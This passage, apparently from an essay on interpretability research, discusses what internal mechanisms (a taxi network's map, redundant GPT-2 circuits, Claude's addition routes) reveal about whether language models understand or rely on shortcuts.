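In the other case, a network trained on directions for Manhattan taxis sometimes produced routes that implied impossible streets. Its makers concluded in 2024 that it had not learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to how it tracked the taxi's position. The map alone would have shown only a correlation, so their argument depends on the explanation of the errors.

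A mechanism can also be hard to identify because a model may have several for the same task. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task with everything else switched off, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections it had already found. They found several working sets that overlapped little. If removing a component has no visible effect, the model may therefore still have been using it, because another component may have taken over. For the same reason, a model that solves a new problem without the mechanism researchers have studied hasn't necessarily switched to a shortcut.

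Queloz and Beckmann also warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding because it uses a crude rule. The rule may be one part of a sound method, as the rough estimate is when Claude adds 36 and 59. People who add on paper also rely on memorised sums of single digits. Claude's two routes would correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 if the estimate were always less than five away from the true total.

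The school method differs from Claude's in how it extends to larger numbers. A child can add two ten-digit numbers by repeating the same steps, whereas Claude's rough route would have to estimate a total in the billions to within five. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't amount to competence, because it would be useless for new cases. By that standard, a set of narrow rules counts as competence within the range it covers, and only problems outside that range can show whether the model has anything more general. Knowing the mechanism still helps the experimenter decide where to look for failures.

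Variables raise the opposite problem, because association may have produced them. Training reduces a network's errors much as learning under the Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces an animal's surprise. A defender of the associative view can accept that the network has variables and say that association built them. That may be true of how the network learned, but it gives up the claim that the finished network only responds to familiar cues. If "association" also covers a mechanism that works on tokens the network has never seen together, it is the filler term that Dacey complained about. The associative view is stronger for arithmetic, where the rules are narrow and each is tied to particular numbers.

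Defenders of the abstract view can point to Yang's patches and to the calculator that handles both months and sums. They don't mind that training built these mechanisms gradually or that the parts are simple, since the same is true of a human brain. But a model can have an abstract mechanism and still give an answer that comes from other mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on a model that had a mechanism for judging whether an argument was logically valid, yet was less likely to accept valid arguments when their premises were implausible, because other mechanisms responded to the content.

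The mixed view fits these results most easily, since Claude used both a shortcut and an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin. Its defenders need to predict which mechanism will control the answer, or the view could explain any result after the fact. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that variety in training is one thing to measure. If that holds for larger models, a model trained on a relation in many different settings should show a high flip rate and pass when the roles are reversed, while one trained on the same number of examples from a few settings should be more likely to fail.
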